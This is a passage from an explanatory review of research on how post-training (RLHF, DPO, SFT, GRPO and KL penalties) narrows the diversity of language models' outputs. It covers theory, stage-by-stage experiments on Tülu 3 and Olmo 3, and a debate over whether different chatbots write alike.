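Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this bias preference collapse, in which the minority's preferences have almost no effect on the policy. They stress that this can happen even with an accurate reward model. In the joke example, the reward model has learned the 60/40 split perfectly, and the minority's share is lost afterwards, when the policy is trained to maximise reward. With no KL penalty, a 51 per cent majority would be enough to produce joke A every time. With a β of 0.01, the same majority would produce joke A 98 per cent of the time.

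Slocum and colleagues reach the same formula and apply it to an 80/20 split in preferences. At a β of 0.1, the trained model gives the majority's choice 99.9999 per cent of the probability. They add that where a writer might use either of two synonyms, a trained model would nearly always use one. This requires some preference between the synonyms, since equal rewards leave the reference model's odds unchanged, but a slight one is enough. If raters chose one synonym 52 per cent of the time, a β of 0.01 would make it about 3,000 times as likely as the other.

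Pooling votes makes this worse in one respect, because the policy can concentrate on an answer that no rater likes best. In the earlier case of three raters and four jokes, the joke about the mugging was nobody's favourite, but it beat each of the three odd jokes by two votes to one. With a β of 0.1 and a reference model that gives all four jokes equal probability, the optimal policy would produce the mugging joke 99.7 per cent of the time.

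A policy reproduces the raters' split only if β is 1 and the reference model gives the answers equal probability. Xiao and colleagues point out that the second condition is practically impossible. The reference model can also tilt the result towards the answer that fewer raters preferred. If it gave joke A 20 per cent and joke B 80, a β of 1 would leave A with 27 per cent, although most raters preferred A.

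Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided real reference models are by sampling two answers to each of many prompts with Llama 2 7B and with OPT-1.3B, a smaller model from Meta. They then calculated how probable one answer was relative to the other. This relative probability was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. The likely reason is length, since a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one. But a long answer also has many more near-copies with the same content, which a reader would count together, so comparing single answers is rather artificial.

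Siding with the majority can be reasonable, because some disagreement is error. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from Anthropic, where much of the variation is probably random. If 40 per cent of raters misjudged a factual answer, a policy that gave the better answer 98 per cent of the time would beat one that copied their mistakes. But mistakes and differences in taste both enter the formula only as a reward gap, so they have the same effect on the policy. A developer wants a model to give the better factual answer nearly every time, but if it favours one joke as strongly, the two-fifths of the audience who prefer another will almost never hear it.

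### Why the penalty doesn't prevent this

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference model, and Conjecture's 2023 post gave it as a reason why RLHF might not cause more collapse than other fine-tuning. Two published proofs seem to disagree about whether it prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that, with any KL penalty, the best policy gives some probability to every answer the reference model can produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from the same formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025).

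Both proofs are correct, and the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. An answer's probability can be above zero but too small to matter. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with a β of 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely before training. No user will ever see the second answer, so the penalty doesn't prevent collapse in practice.

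The outcome depends on how large β is relative to the reward gaps. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, GX-Chen and colleagues found that a weak penalty (small β) left only the highest-scoring answer. A strong penalty (large β) preserved more of the good answers, though not all of them evenly, and left more probability on bad ones. The penalty treats good and bad rare answers alike, so only the score separates them.

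Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty itself, which sounds odd when removing it would leave only the top answer. Their argument rests on splitting it in two:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first part, the entropy *H*, rewards varied answers. The second rewards answers to which the reference model assigns high probability. One number, β, sets the weight of both, so a developer who lowers β to let the policy improve on the reference model also lowers the reward for variety, intentionally or not. The fault they identify is this shared weight, and an altered objective could weight the two parts separately.

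#### The direction of the penalty

Another common explanation is that developers use the KL divergence in the wrong direction. The usual version, reverse KL, averages over the policy's own answers. It penalises the policy heavily for producing answers that are unlikely under the reference model, but only mildly for never producing answers that are likely under it. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers instead, and becomes infinite if the policy gives any of them zero probability. Textbooks therefore describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering.

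GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition comes from a different situation. If someone fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, reverse KL settles on one peak and forward KL stretches over both. The bell curve can't match the distribution, so the kind of error matters. A large language model is flexible enough to match a target with many peaks, and then either divergence can fall to zero. In reward maximisation, the direction of the penalty changes the target itself. With forward KL the best policy is

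$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\Lambda-r(x,y)}$$

where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. With rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 and a β of 0.05, this formula gives the three jokes 84, 12 and 4 per cent, compared with 92, 7.5 and 0.7 for the usual penalty. If the rewards are equal, the jokes again keep their shares of 50, 30 and 20.

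The example supports GX-Chen and colleagues on the main point, since the first joke dominates under both forward and reverse KL, and more so as β falls. But the direction still matters. At a β of 0.01, the third joke has a probability of 1 per cent under forward KL and less than one in a billion under reverse KL. A sample of a few hundred answers would probably include it under forward KL, but almost certainly not under reverse KL.

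Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, defend the older view with experiments on maths problems and database queries. Models trained with the usual penalty, or with none, could afterwards solve only about 85 per cent of the problems they had solved before. Training with forward KL avoided much of this loss, but it also added a kind of rehearsal. The method first collected the original model's answers to problems that model nearly always got right, then kept training on them. It used no penalty on the harder problems. The result shows that rehearsal helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the penalty's direction.

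#### A test with two right answers

GX-Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which every correct answer received the same reward. They asked a 3-billion-weight Qwen model for a random whole number that was either 1 or 2. The model received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with several values of β and random seeds.

With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number. Most of these collapsed to 1, which was the more likely answer from the start, and the rest to 2. The formula for the best policy can't explain this on its own, because equal rewards should have preserved the starting odds between 1 and 2 at any value of β. Something in the training process must have pushed the policy past the optimum.

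### Collapse during training

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look for the cause in that process. They consider training that maximises the average reward and nothing else. Each possible answer has its own logit, and training repeatedly moves the logits in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Under these conditions the odds between answers *i* and *j* change at the rate

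$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j$$

where *p* is an answer's current probability and *a* is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's current average. The probabilities are in the equation because the model learns from answers it has sampled. An answer that is twice as likely turns up twice as often and so receives twice the reinforcement, which makes it likelier still.

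If the three jokes were the only possible answers and all had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and training would not change their probabilities. Sinha and colleagues' conclusion that collapse is inevitable, even among answers with equal rewards, is therefore slightly too strong. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) notes that the update is also zero in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) when every answer in a group has the same reward. GRPO is a popular algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average.

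The drift happens only while the model still gives some worse answers. Suppose it tells a joke 80 per cent of the time, with the three jokes in their usual proportions of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and produces something else the other 20 per cent. A joke gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. Each joke then has an advantage of 0.2, but the most common joke gets two and a half times as much reinforcement as the least common. By the time 99 per cent of the answers are jokes, Sinha and colleagues' equation puts the three jokes' shares at about 69, 20 and 11 per cent. After that the drift continues ever more slowly, because the advantages shrink as the bad answers disappear. A model can therefore narrow its range of answers simply by learning to do the task, even when every joke gets the same reward.

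Whether this happens, and how fast, depends on how one models a training step. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) uses equations from evolutionary biology in which the odds between two answers change by the difference in their scores, without the extra factor of probability. Under these equations, equally correct answers keep their relative shares in GRPO while wrong answers disappear. The jokes would still be at 50, 30 and 20 once the model had learned to always tell a joke.

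They find that other algorithms behave differently. STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, has a winner-takes-all dynamic like the one Sinha and colleagues describe. DPO pushes equally preferred answers towards equal probabilities. Neither set of equations closely describes a real language model, because a real model's answers don't have separate logits. A training step that makes one joke more likely also changes the probabilities of thousands of others through the shared weights.

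#### Random drift

Even on Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's account, GRPO does nothing to preserve the balance among correct answers. Each update uses a small sample, so by chance some answers turn up more often than their probabilities predict. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) tested this in a simulation where three of the possible outputs were correct and there was no KL penalty. When all three started with the same probability, GRPO reinforced whichever was overrepresented, and the policy collapsed to one of them at random.

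An answer that has become rare seldom recovers. If a joke has a probability of 1 per cent and the software samples eight answers per prompt, the joke appears in only about 8 per cent of the groups of eight. When it doesn't appear, it gets no reinforcement, and it loses probability each time another good answer gains. A policy with one correct answer scores as well under the objective as a policy with three, so nothing in the objective reverses the loss.

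Chance and reinforcement together fit the results of the "1 or 2" experiment better than the optimum does. The number that is more likely early in training usually ends up dominant, but a chance run of samples can put the other number ahead.

Sinha and colleagues say their equation also holds with a KL penalty, as long as the objective is still expected return. But adding a penalty changes the objective, and their proof doesn't include one. With a penalty, an answer's reward falls as the policy makes it more likely than the reference model did. At the best policy, all the penalised rewards are equal, so the systematic drift stops there. The penalty has to be strong enough to overcome the noise. GX-Chen and colleagues used a penalty in the "1 or 2" runs, with β as high as 0.03 in the runs they plotted over time, and the runs still collapsed. Many developers now leave the penalty out for RLVR,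 so nothing counteracts the drift.

#### Many routes to one outcome

Another test by Sinha and colleagues may be relevant to prose. A program on a small grid could reach either of two goals for the same reward, with 35 paths to one and 7 to the other. It found both early in GRPO training, but soon went to the goal with 35 paths nearly every time, even with a bonus for entropy. The program was more likely to reach that goal at the start because more paths led to it, so reaching it was reinforced more.

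A story idea that a model can word in many ways would have the same kind of head start over one it can word in only a few. This is an inference from the grid, and nobody has tested it on stories. Sinha and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight Gemma model on three reasoning tasks with many valid answers, this time with a KL penalty. After GRPO, repeated sampling recovered 16, 32 and 10 per cent of the valid answers. They give no figures for the model before training, so we can't tell how much of this narrow coverage GRPO caused.

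The habits that readers complain about may spread in a related way. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes how training can amplify traits that the reward doesn't target. It derives the Price equation, which biologists use to follow a trait through a population. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait changes in proportion to its covariance with reproductive success, or here with reward. If the answers that solve a problem also tend to open with a cheerful sentence, cheerful openings will increase even though the reward doesn't depend on them. In the paper's experiments, the equation's estimates closely tracked the changes in models trained with GRPO. A trait that spreads like this across many kinds of prompt would make text more uniform, even if no single answer became dominant.

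### What the proofs leave out

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. A β of 0.05 is a weak penalty if typical gaps between good answers are 0.1, as in the jokes, but would be a strong one if they were 0.001. The usual range of 0.01 to 0.1 is therefore not enough to determine how concentrated a particular company's target is.

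GRPO can also magnify small differences in reward, because it subtracts the group's mean from each reward and normally divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a group contained each of the three jokes once, the rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 would become about +1.2, 0 and −1.2, so a gap of 0.1 would grow to 1.2. This happens when the answers are almost equally good, which is when a developer might want the algorithm to ignore the differences.

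The proofs about the optimum also assume, as Xiao and colleagues state, that the policy can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the exact maximum. Real models use the same weights for every prompt, and their training stops long before the maximum. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the bias, and say that OpenAI appears to rely on it, but they object that the target is still wrong. They are right about the target, though a policy that stops halfway to it may still be fairly varied. Drift and sampling noise can also make a policy more concentrated than the formula predicts. A real model can therefore end up either more varied or less varied than the optimum.

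In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment on open-ended requests, training stayed far from the extreme cases. They trained a small Qwen3 chat model on real users' prompts, using scores from a reward model, and tested it on creative questions. Ordinary GRPO raised the average training reward from 10.9 to 14.8, while the number of meaningfully different answers per prompt went from 4.01 to 3.96, a change well within the margin of error. A policy at an optimum with a single answer would have given about one. The answers' diversity in meaning, measured with embeddings, fell from 0.220 to 0.193, and their diversity in wording rose from 0.413 to 0.497. The model had already been through post-training, so it may have had less variety left to lose.

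## At which training stage diversity is lost

The critics' fourth premise is that training makes models' answers less varied on prompts that have many good answers. A base model goes through several stages of training to become a finished chatbot, so comparing the two can show that variety was lost but not at which stage. Identifying the stage requires copies of one model saved after each stage, so the evidence comes from the Allen Institute's Tülu and Olmo models and from models that researchers trained themselves.

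### The first comparisons

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues made the first careful comparison of SFT and RLHF. They trained LLaMA 7B, an early base model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts. They used about 120,000 posts with summaries for SFT, and about 64,000 human choices between summaries to train the reward model. They then maximised the reward using PPO with a β of 0.05. When each model summarised the same post 16 times, the RLHF model's summaries were much more alike than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning.

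The difference across posts was smaller, and it appeared only when Kirk and colleagues used the reward model to change the summarising model's weights. They also drew 16 summaries of each post from the SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. These were at least as diverse across posts, in wording and meaning, as ordinary SFT summaries, so favouring high-scoring summaries didn't by itself reduce diversity across posts.

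This is good evidence against reward maximisation, but Kirk and colleagues didn't include the base model in their diversity comparison, so their results can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. In early tests on general instructions instead of summaries, they saw no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF, perhaps because their measures suit short texts. A stronger KL penalty also made the summaries of each post less diverse. The formula for the best policy predicts the opposite, so this is another sign that real training can end up far from that optimum.

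In 2024, O'Mahony and colleagues measured every step of the pipeline in a controlled series of models. Their paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, found different effects of SFT and reward-based training on token predictions and on whole outputs. Later researchers disagreed about which stage causes the loss. According to Karouzos and colleagues, earlier studies had attributed it to SFT for reasoning problems, DPO for stories and the reward step for creative tasks. These studies used different models, data and tasks, so each could be right about its own case.

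### Poems from Tülu 3

Zhang and colleagues, who named typicality bias, included the base model when they compared training stages. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and versions of Tülu 3 70B, which the Allen Institute made from it by applying SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. They had each model continue poems, and scored diversity as the mean distance between the continuations' embeddings, written as a percentage. The score fell from 45.4 per cent for the base model to 20.8 per cent after SFT and 10.8 per cent after DPO.

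SFT removed 54 per cent of the base model's diversity, and DPO then removed another 22 per cent of the original amount. SFT's loss was more than twice as large, but DPO had less diversity left to remove. It removed 48 per cent of what remained after SFT, which is almost as large a share as SFT took from the base model. Ranking the methods by percentage points lost therefore understates how strongly the later one narrows a model.

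Some of the diversity in the base model's 45.4 per cent score was not worth keeping, because a base model continuing a poem can start writing readers' comments or a biography of the poet, which raises the score. Zhang and colleagues accept the drop at SFT as a trade-off for getting a model to follow instructions. The drop at DPO is harder to justify this way, because the SFT model could already follow instructions.

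### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues ran a much larger test on Olmo 3 in April 2026. They compared the seven-billion-weight base model and 12 models of the same size that the Allen Institute had made from it by three training routes.

- **Think**, the reasoning version, followed its SFT on two other models' answers with DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs and then RLVR without a KL penalty.
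- **Instruct**, the ordinary chat version, branched off after Think's SFT. It had its second, broader round of SFT, then DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same kind of RLVR.
- **RL-Zero** is a set of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO.

Each version answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. The 15 tasks included maths, programming, summaries, short stories and questions about people's values, and most had 500 prompts. The table shows how the average distance between the answers' embeddings changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's figure. The Tülu 3 row gives Zhang and colleagues' results in the same form.

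| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |
| Tülu 3, poems only | −54 | −22 | not included | 24% |

Almost all of Think's diversity loss happened at SFT. Instruct lost less at SFT and more at DPO, and the two finished at almost the same level. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data determine when the loss happens, since both versions went through the same three methods in the same order. They suggest that DPO had little effect on Think because its responses were already so similar that DPO had few differences to amplify. This explanation fits the figures, but they didn't test it.

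Schaffelder and Gatt's *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* also found that fine-tuning on model-written text from diverse sources can preserve more of a model's range. In Olmo 3, however, DPO removed most of the advantage of the broader data, so the final chatbot was no more varied. A developer who collects answers from ten models instead of two, then runs the usual preference training, may not get a more varied chatbot either.

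#### Stories and opinions

Whether SFT or DPO removed more diversity depended on the task, which the averages don't show. DPO's 23 points in the Instruct line come mostly from summaries, maths, factual questions and predicting what a program will output. On that last task, SFT removed 9 per cent of the base model's diversity and DPO removed 63. On the four most open-ended tasks (general instructions, short stories, questions about values and requests from real users), SFT removed about 56 per cent on average and DPO about 10. For stories alone, the figures were 49 and 9.

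On the prompts that critics of chatbot prose care about, SFT caused most of the loss of diversity, even in the line where DPO looked important. But some of that loss came from Think's SFT, which had already cut the average distance between stories from 0.54 to 0.24. The second round of SFT raised it only to 0.28. Nobody has trained the base model on Instruct's broader data alone, so we can't tell whether those data would have halved the distance or barely changed it.

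#### Reinforcement learning on its own

The 93 per cent figure for RL-Zero is high partly because these models had changed very little from the base model, and a model that still writes like the base model will have most of its variety. The figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that reinforcement learning does not reduce diversity. The RL-Zero models solved between 50 and 61 per cent of a set of school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. When an AI judge compared their stories with the base model's, it preferred each about half the time.

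The longest-trained programming model is a better test than some of the other six. It solved about 66 per cent of one set of programming problems at the first attempt, while a version with less training solved about 3 per cent. The average distance between answers fell only from 0.46 to 0.44, so a model can learn a lot from reinforcement learning while its answers stay nearly as far apart. The kind of reward also mattered a little. The model trained to follow instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's diversity across all 15 tasks, and the first programming model kept 88 per cent.

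These results don't test the critics' claim about human taste, because the rewards came from programs that checked answers and didn't reward familiar prose. RL-Zero shows that maximising some rewards leaves stories about as varied as before, as expected when the rewards are unrelated to stories.

#### Confounds

All 13 models are fairly small and come from one developer. The Tülu 3 result suggests that a model ten times larger can behave similarly, at least on poems. Some test problems, mainly in maths and programming, overlap with the training data, but the stories and value questions hardly do. The temperature of 0.6 used for all the models is lower than the developer recommends for the base model, but it reduced the base model's diversity by only 11 per cent, so it can't explain a loss of 62 per cent. The diversity measure ignores quality, and on some tasks much of the lost variety was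 among wrong answers.

### The same story in different words

Olmo 3 lost diversity in meaning, not in wording. Across the 15 tasks, the Vendi score, which estimates the number of different answers, fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the finished models. This was clearest in the stories. The average distance between Think's stories about the same prompt fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of how many different phrases they contained rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

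Zhang and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. They gave a chatbot the opening "Without a goodbye" three times, and in every story it wrote, a woman called Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. In one her favourite mug is on the drying rack, in another a mug with a lipstick stain is on the nightstand, and in the third the coffee machine is untouched. Few of the sentences match, but each story adds little to the other two.

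Token-by-token sampling helps to explain this. Most sentences can continue in several equally good ways, so two runs soon differ in their wording. The plot depends on far fewer choices, and most of them come early. Once nearly all the probability is on Elara vanishing, later draws change only details, such as where she left her mug. Yun and colleagues' finding that chat templates reduce the entropy of a model's token choices early in the answer fits this account. The account also explains why raising the temperature may produce new adjectives but the same plot.

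The rise from 0.23 to 0.80 probably exaggerates how much the wording improved. Base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures, and a repetitive story contains few different phrases. At its recommended settings, the base model scored 0.36 instead of 0.23. Part of the increase after training may therefore come from less repetition within each story rather than more variety between stories.

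Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to check whether answers contradicted one another. A score of 1 means that agreement and contradiction balance out, and a higher score means more contradiction. The base model's stories scored 1.16, Think's 1.12 and Instruct's 1.02. Kirk and colleagues had likewise found no clear difference between SFT and RLHF on a similar measure. But contradictions don't make stories different in a way a reader would value. For example, Elara leaves no note in one version, and in another her partner finds one on the fridge.

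Contradiction matters more when people ask for opinions. On prompts from PRISM, many of which concern values and disputed subjects, both finished models lost 78 per cent of the base model's diversity. Think's answers still scored 1.04 for contradiction, compared with 0.95 for Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't determine whether Think's answers reflected a range of views or were merely inconsistent.

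### Removing the written reasoning

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. This reasoning could itself make the answers similar, if the model lists several plots each time and repeatedly picks the safest. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section, so that the model answered immediately. They scored diversity on the final answers alone, both with and without the reasoning.

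Excluding summaries, the average distance between the finished model's answers was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, accuracy on the school maths problems fell from 93 to 75 per cent. Variety didn't return, probably because SFT had trained the model on complete examples containing both reasoning and an answer. This training made the teachers' kind of answer more likely, as well as their kind of reasoning, and removing the reasoning doesn't undo the change to the answer.

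Karouzos and colleagues go further and say that diversity didn't recover on any task. Their own figures for summaries contradict this:

| Summaries by the finished Think model | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts: average distance | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Reddit posts: preferred to a reference summary | 38% | 13% | 26% |
| News articles: average distance | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
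| News articles: preferred to a reference summary | 98% | 50% | 48% |

Without its reasoning, the model's summaries were nearly as varied as the base model's, but an AI judge liked them much less. Much of the recovered variety may therefore consist of poor summaries. The variety of its stories also rose slightly, from 0.20 to 0.25, still less than half the base model's 0.54.

This experiment is consistent with Yun and colleagues' finding that models' output is more varied without the chat template, because Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning but still addressed the model as a chatbot. They acknowledge that the test was also unnatural, since Think had learned to answer after reasoning, not after an empty space.

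### Continuing published stories

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models continue existing stories, which leaves much less open than a request for a new one. They cut each story off 40, 60, 80 or 90 per cent of the way through, sampled five continuations of each opening from four versions of a 32-billion-weight OLMo model (base, SFT, DPO and RLVR), and compared these with what the human author had written. The stories included 3,023 from *The New Yorker*, 230 that recruited writers had produced in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish.

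They looked first at pace. For each pair of neighbouring sentences they measured the distance in meaning, then calculated how much these steps varied in size within a continuation. An author who stays on one subject for a while and then changes it abruptly gets a high score, and one who moves on by the same amount each time gets a low score. They also used an embedding model for style, which gives similar numbers to texts with a similar manner whatever their subject. These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

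| Writer | Unevenness of steps | Variety of style across stories (human = 1) | Variety of style for one opening (base = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.105 | 1 | not available |
| Base | 0.096 | 6.0 | 1 |
| After SFT | 0.089 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| After DPO | 0.081 | 0.49 | about 0.4 |
| After RLVR | 0.081 | 0.52 | about 0.4 |

In the last two columns, the largest loss occurs at different stages. Across stories, SFT made by far the largest change, but the base model had been six times as varied as the human authors, and SFT brought it close to their level. DPO then reduced diversity to about half the human level. Compared with human writing rather than the base model, the main loss therefore came with preference training. Among continuations of a single opening, DPO also reduced diversity more than SFT did, removing about half of what was left after SFT.

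This differs from the result for the smaller Olmo 3 model, whose stories lost half their diversity by the end of SFT and little afterwards. One study compared style and the other meaning. The tasks also differed, and a long opening already settles the characters and the situation, so the model is less likely to write the usual plot it learned in SFT.

The effect of SFT is also less certain than the effects of the later stages. The base model received only the opening, while the other three received it in a chat template with an instruction to continue. A template can narrow a model's output without any training, so some of the apparent effect of SFT may come from the prompt. The comparison between SFT and DPO doesn't have this problem.

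#### Less conflict, one style

A classifier labelled the main emotion in each sentence. In the human endings, about 20 per cent of sentences were labelled as conflict and about 21 per cent as surprise or curiosity. The base model overused both, at 47 and 33 per cent. Post-training reduced them to 7.5 and 13 per cent, well below the human level, and raised the share of neutral sentences to 45 per cent, compared with 29 per cent in the human endings.

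The model also stopped adapting its style to the story it was continuing. Human authors in *The New Yorker* write very differently from those on StoryStar. The largest difference in style between any two of the three collections was 0.61 on the study's scale for the human writing, but 0.01 for the finished model's continuations. The model was given between 40 and 90 per cent of each story, yet it continued them all in much the same voice. This is a loss of diversity across prompts, and arguably also over-alignment, because continuing a story normally means keeping its style.

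Li and colleagues checked three other model families, but only before and after all post-training. The share of sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity fell in every family and for every collection. On *New Yorker* stories, however, the drop from between 55 and 68 per cent to between 33 and 39 per cent brought the models closer to the human figure of 41 per cent, so the overshoot in OLMo may not be typical. The study also had no human readers, and Li and colleagues do not claim that the flatter continuations are worse.

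### One-sided training by three methods

In all these comparisons, the stages differ in both data and method, so either could explain a difference between them. In an October 2026 experiment on default collapse and steerability loss, Dierking and colleagues controlled what the training was meant to teach by having every run teach a model the same kind of one-sided lesson, such as a preference for individualism over collectivism.

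The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 with SFT, GPT-4.1 mini also with DPO, and Llama 3.1 also with RLHF. Each model family went through 12 separate SFT runs, one for each end of six cultural scales. To check that a model had learned a general preference and not particular answers, the researchers held out every question about work or family and a third of the questions on other subjects.

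All three methods produced both effects, and the default collapse also occurred on questions about work and family that were not in any model's training data. With DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty made the models even harder to steer after the same number of training steps, as one would expect from the formula for the best policy.

Random drift from small samples, one possible cause of narrowing, played no part in the RLHF runs. Each question had only two permitted answers, so Dierking and colleagues could calculate the average reward exactly instead of sampling answers during training. The models collapsed because the objective favoured one side.

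Steerability declined later in training when models answered in their own words instead of choosing between two options. Some models that would no longer pick the collectivist option on request could still argue for it. Much of the lost steerability also returned after brief training in which the models only had to recognise which answer expressed which view. This training mostly left their default preference unchanged, so a model that can't express a view on request may still be easy to retrain to do so.

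The experiment shows that the choice between SFT, DPO and RLHF matters less when all three are used to teach the same one-sided lesson. It doesn't show which method narrows a model most, because training steps aren't comparable across methods and the experiment used different models for DPO and RLHF.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) took one SFT version of LLaMA 7B and trained it separately with PPO, DPO and two newer methods for learning from preferences, KTO and ORPO. Overall diversity was similar for all four. But the overall score averages a measure of wording with measures of meaning and logic, and Olmo 3 shows that wording can become more varied while meaning narrows. The average could therefore stay level despite a serious loss of diversity in meaning. The embedding measure did show differences between the methods.

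### How far RLHF is to blame

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both lost most of their diversity without RLHF in the strict sense, since both used DPO followed by RLVR. Kirk and colleagues' summaries show that RLHF can also reduce the diversity of a model's output after SFT, so it is one cause among several.

Critics often use the name more loosely, for everything that turns a base model into an assistant. In that sense their fourth premise is well supported, because Tülu's poems and the output of both finished Olmo 3 models were far less varied in meaning than the output of their base models. But the loose name suggests that human feedback caused this loss, and in both cases the largest single loss came at SFT, before the models had trained on any preferences. Tülu's poems had lost about half of their variety by the end of that stage, which is hard to attribute to raters' taste.

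Preference training may be partly responsible for the diversity lost during SFT. Chat models wrote most of the SFT answers, and some of those models, such as GPT-4, one of the sources for Olmo 3 Instruct, had been through RLHF. If a teacher model always uses the same plot for a story about a missing woman, a student model that imitates it will learn that plot, and a stage-by-stage comparison will attribute the loss to SFT. The same possibility was raised about text-davinci-002 in 2022, and none of these experiments rules it out.

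A direct test would train three copies of one base model on answers to the same prompts, with one copy learning from people's answers, one from a base model's and one from a finished chatbot's. If only the copy trained on the chatbot's answers lost diversity, the critics could fairly blame preferences that the chatbot had learned earlier. Until somebody runs that test, "post-training" is a more accurate name for the cause than "RLHF".

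## Whether different models write alike

Some critics argue that the problem extends beyond mode collapse in single models, and that the big chatbots all now give the same answers and use the same phrases.

Preference training is only one possible reason that different models write alike. Base models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, so they may favour the same wording before any post-training. Developers also train models on answers written by other companies' models, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, and this can spread a habit even if no rater likes it. A study that finds two chatbots alike is evidence that preference training made them so only if it rules out the other two causes.

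### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, who tested more than 70 models and describe 25 in detail. They sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts from Infinity-Chat, then compared the answers' embeddings. For 79 per cent of the combinations of model and prompt, the average similarity between two of the model's answers was above 0.8.

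Answers from different models were nearly as close. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same prompt ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, scored 0.81. Both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases. Two Qwen models, both from Alibaba, gave the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

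Jiang and colleagues call this convergence the Artificial Hivemind. Their main example was how models responded when asked for a metaphor about time. They plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models on a two-dimensional chart and originally reported just two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

#### The re-evaluation

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed much of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026). They gave almost the same request to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and used a language model to record what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them. The next most common images were a sculptor (18.4 per cent), a pickpocket (16.4) and a weaver (13.6), followed by dozens of rarer ones. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because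 some answers listed several metaphors.

They also labelled 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 open-weight models. The river accounted for 90.2 per cent of these and the weaver for only 3.3 per cent. So the second cluster was mostly an artefact of the chart, which reduces embeddings with hundreds of dimensions to two. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own data, those two dimensions captured between 25 and 41 per cent of the variation.

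This correction doesn't make the models look much more varied. Most of the rarer metaphors came from five models that tended to answer with a list. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1 per cent used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, less than if the answers had been split evenly between two metaphors. However, Jiang and colleagues also chose a subject, time, that favoured their conclusion. Of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, including love, travel and food, time produced the least varied answers, or close to it, on most of their measures.

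Their more important objection is that a similarity score of 0.8, the threshold, can't show that two answers contain the same idea. Jiang and colleagues had compared their scores with the 0.1 to 0.2 typical of answers to different prompts, which answers to the same prompt can easily exceed. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. When they identified different ideas by clustering the embeddings, the median similarity was 0.72, and 32 per cent of the pairs scored above 0.8. When they had a language model label the ideas, the median was 0.70, and 20 per cent scored above 0.8.

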